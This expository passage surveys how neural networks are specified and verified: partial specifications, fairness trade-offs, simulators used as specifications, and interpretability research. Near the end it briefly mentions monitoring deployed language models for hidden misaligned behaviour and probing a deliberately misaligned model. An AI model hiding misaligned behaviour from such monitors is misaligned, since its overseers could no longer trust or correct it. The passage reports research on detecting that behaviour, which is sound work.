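A complete specification allows exactly one output for each permitted input, while a partial specification may allow several. Albarghouthi and *Verification of Neural Networks (Lecture Notes)* (2026) both make the point that people can formalise useful properties even where correctness is unclear. Salay and Czarnecki list several kinds of partial specification, and most of the examples in the table are theirs.

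| Kind of requirement | Example | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Necessary condition | Anything at least 8 feet tall is not a pedestrian | The checker has to work out height from an image |
| Sufficient condition | A standing figure with a head, torso, two arms and two legs is a pedestrian | It does not cover a person in a wheelchair, and the checker has to recognise limbs |
| Invariance | Moving a pedestrian within the image does not change the answer | It covers only the changes that someone has listed |
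| Equivariance | Rotating an image rotates a low-resolution copy of it by the same angle | It applies only where the output should change in a known way |
| Context | A pedestrian cannot be inside a shop window | The checker needs to know about the surroundings |
| Probability | The heights of detected pedestrians follow a known distribution | It cannot show that any single answer is wrong |

Invariance is useful because nobody has to know the right answer. If g is a change to the image, such as moving its contents one pixel to the right, the requirement is

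F(g(x)) = F(x) for every permitted image x

where F is the network. If the two answers differ, at least one is wrong. This works even for language models. Levy and Perl cite research in which small changes to the form of a harmful request made leading models switch between refusing and complying 5 to 20 percent of the time. Engineers can recognise this as a fault without first agreeing which requests a model should refuse.

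These requirements also share a weakness in that a function can meet them by giving every input the same output. A sign reader that answers "A" to every image is perfectly robust, and a lending program that refuses everyone treats men and women alike. Monotonicity rules out all but 168 of the 65,536 functions of four true-or-false inputs, but the 168 include "always true" and "always false". Certifiers therefore have to combine such proofs with evidence of accuracy.

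A stronger robustness requirement does not solve this. Girard-Satabin and colleagues define a network as globally robust if any two inputs less than a small distance ε apart always get the same class. A series of changes, each smaller than ε, can turn a photograph of an "A" sign into one of a "B" sign. Each change must leave the class the same, so the two photographs get the same class. If the requirement covers every possible image, only a network that gives them all the same class can meet it.

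Usable definitions have to make exceptions, as Kresse and colleagues did for logic-gate networks by leaving out low-confidence answers. In 2019, Girard-Satabin and colleagues considered global robustness intractable to verify. *Branch and Bound for Relational Verification of Neural Networks* (2026) addresses a version with two tolerances for feed-forward networks, in which signals pass through the layers in one direction. Specification languages have also been a limitation. *The CAISAR Platform* explains that VNN-LIB was designed for robustness around one input and originally could not express requirements that compare several networks. *Engineering Reliable Autonomous Systems* (2026) still lists the limited range of properties that people can express as a challenge, along with network size.

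A proof of local robustness lets a certifier extend a correct test result for one photograph of a sign to all near copies of that photograph, provided that the changes do not alter the sign's meaning. To measure how useful this is in practice, engineers could photograph signs on new flights and count how many images fall within a region they have already proved safe. If the proofs cover changes of only two brightness levels, probably very few would, because two frames of the same sign filmed a second apart usually differ by more than that.

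If a network estimates the remaining life of an aircraft component, a proof of monotonicity could show that more wear never leads to a longer estimate anywhere in the permitted range. Measurements could then settle whether more wear ever goes with a longer life in the component itself.

Fairness is partly a matter of choice because, as Vidal and Ferry note, some definitions of it are incompatible. Suppose two groups each contain 100 loan applicants, of whom 50 in one group and 20 in the other would repay. A rule that approves exactly the people who would repay approves 50 percent of the first group and 20 percent of the second. Any rule with equal approval rates must refuse some people who would repay or approve some who would not. A certifier could conclude that a program meets the chosen definition, but no experiment can show which definition a regulator should choose.

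### Simulators as specifications

Many developers already test perception networks on images from a simulator. The simulator generates each image from a list of settings, such as the weather and the position of each pedestrian. Girard-Satabin and colleagues observe that these settings supply the missing right answer. A program that has only an image cannot tell for certain where the pedestrians are, but the settings include their positions.

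Let s be the settings for a scene, g the simulator, which turns the settings into an image, and p the perception network, which tries to recover them. Perfect perception would mean

p(g(s)) = s for every permitted s

Exact recovery is more than most systems need, so Girard-Satabin and colleagues also give a version that allows an error of up to ε:

‖s − p(g(s))‖ ≤ ε for every permitted s

A proof would cover every scene the simulator could generate, including combinations that no tester had thought of. One example is a white truck against a bright sky, which a car's camera failed to tell apart in a fatal crash. Developers can leave out settings that don't matter, such as decoration.

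The method needs a second network or program to decide how to act on the recovered settings. Many developers prefer to train one network to do both jobs because it can perform better. Girard-Satabin and colleagues compare their separation to coding rules that limit loops or ban certain references, which also give up some freedom to make safety easier to establish. Restricting the architecture does help with the specification here, because engineers can write rules about the positions of pedestrians only if the network has to output those positions.

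There is a difficulty with hidden objects. If two scenes s₁ and s₂ produce the same image, the network must give the same answer for both, and that answer can be within ε of both only if

‖s₁ − s₂‖ ≤ 2ε

Suppose a pedestrian behind a truck could be in either of two places 4 metres apart, and the image is the same in both cases. If the network may be wrong by at most 1 metre, no network can meet the requirement, because no single estimate is within 1 metre of both places. Girard-Satabin and colleagues suggest that a requirement relaxed to allow some error can be met even when different scenes produce the same image, but this works only if those scenes are close together. Engineers have to exclude the others, as the runway case study does by assuming that nothing hides the runway.

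The paper's own demonstration is very simple. A simulator places white one-pixel obstacles on a small black image, and a network must raise an alert exactly when an obstacle is in the bottom half. The abstract reports a successful proof, but the experiments section leaves the results to a later version. Even a 9-by-9 image has about 2.4 × 10²⁴ possible patterns, so a proof would cover far more of them than testing could. However, a few lines of ordinary code could do the same task.

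Realistic simulators are much harder to include in a proof, because the proof has to cover how they draw every object. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) describes a related method that uses a second neural network in the specification to represent realistic changes to an image. The paper acknowledges that the guarantee is only as good as that network. For runways and other objects with known shapes, a geometric model may be more trustworthy. *Correct-by-Construction Vision-based Pose Estimation using Geometric Generative Models* (2026) applies such models to estimating position and orientation from images.

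A successful proof would allow a certifier to conclude that a runway detector is accurate to within a stated number of pixels on the simulator's images of every permitted approach. Engineers could test whether that conclusion holds for real runways by flying approaches with accurate position equipment and comparing the detector's errors with the proved limit. If real images within the permitted conditions repeatedly produced larger errors, the simulator would be inadequate as a specification. Otherwise, the case for using it would be stronger, although flights could never cover every condition.

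### Recovering a description from inside the network

Mechanistic interpretability is the attempt to work out from a network's weights and internal signals how it produces its outputs. If it gave engineers a readable description of what a network does, they could compare that with what they want it to do, reject the parts they dislike and adopt the rest as requirements. Salay and Czarnecki note that a person who could follow a pedestrian detector's reasoning could spot bad logic without a written specification, because everyone is an expert on recognising pedestrians.

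Two leading research teams have moved away from seeking a complete description. In December 2025, Google DeepMind's team announced in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that it had turned from ambitious reverse-engineering to problems it could work on directly, measuring progress with experiments. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) described a similar change at Anthropic on 3 December 2026. Anthropic's team had mainly aimed to understand networks fully by breaking them into interpretable components. It now gives more weight to research likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months, such as detecting misaligned behaviour that a model does not reveal in its written reasoning.

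Lindsey reports that fully explaining a model's mechanisms has proved difficult, while translating its internal activity into text is proving more practical. Anthropic already uses such tools to monitor its deployed models, but does not yet consider them reliable enough to be a primary safeguard.

*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes one of these tools. One language model turns a list of internal signals into a written description, and another tries to reconstruct the signals from the description alone. Training rewards both models for accurate reconstruction but does not explicitly reward faithful descriptions, so a description might help the second model while misleading a person. Still, AI agents with the tool did better than agents without it at investigating a model that researchers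 had deliberately misaligned.

Other researchers have become more hopeful about describing individual neurons. Many had given up because a single neuron often responds to things that seem unrelated. Cammarata's *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* argues that this evidence was largely misread. Preliminary checks of Qwen3-32B, an openly available language model, suggested that about 90 percent of neurons' strong positive or negative responses have one main job, and that only 2 to 4 percent are not yet understood. Cammarata, who works at the interpretability company Goodfire, calls the argument a working hypothesis and warns that the percentages depend on what counts as one job.

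*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) examines what neurons add to a model's output. In about 1 percent or less of sampled cases, a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once. One neuron adds the name "John" both for the author of the fourth Gospel and for John the Ripper, a password-cracking program. The paper also found that a model usually stores a fact across many neurons, so describing one neuron is not enough to predict what the model will output about that fact.

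*Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) tested whether short descriptions could predict what neurons do in a more recent Qwen model. Given a neuron's description, another language model could tell passages that activate the neuron from random text with 95 percent accuracy. A harder test switched a neuron off and replaced it with a simulation based on its description. For strong activations, the simulation recovered 73 percent of the performance that could be restored.

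These results are encouraging for research but far from what a certifier needs. If a reviewer relied on 100 descriptions that were each right 95 percent of the time, independently of one another, all 100 would be right less than 1 percent of the time. A large language model also has more than a million neurons, so a full list of descriptions would be too long for anyone to review. For now, a certifier could use interpretability to find faults or choose what to test, but could not conclude from a failure to find a fault that there was none.

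Two kinds of result would make interpretability a credible source of specifications. First, reviewers given only the recovered descriptions would have to reliably identify networks in which researchers had hidden faults, such as misreading signs at dusk, and raise few false alarms about the others. Second, verifiers would have to prove that each description matches its network throughout the operational design domain. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) works towards such proofs for circuits, the parts of a network that produce a particular behaviour. However, Ladner and Althoff's proofs about GPT-2 still cover only one layer at a time, and Manino and colleagues report that verification remains difficult for networks with more than a few million neurons. A small network with a few physical inputs would therefore be a more realistic first test than a language model.
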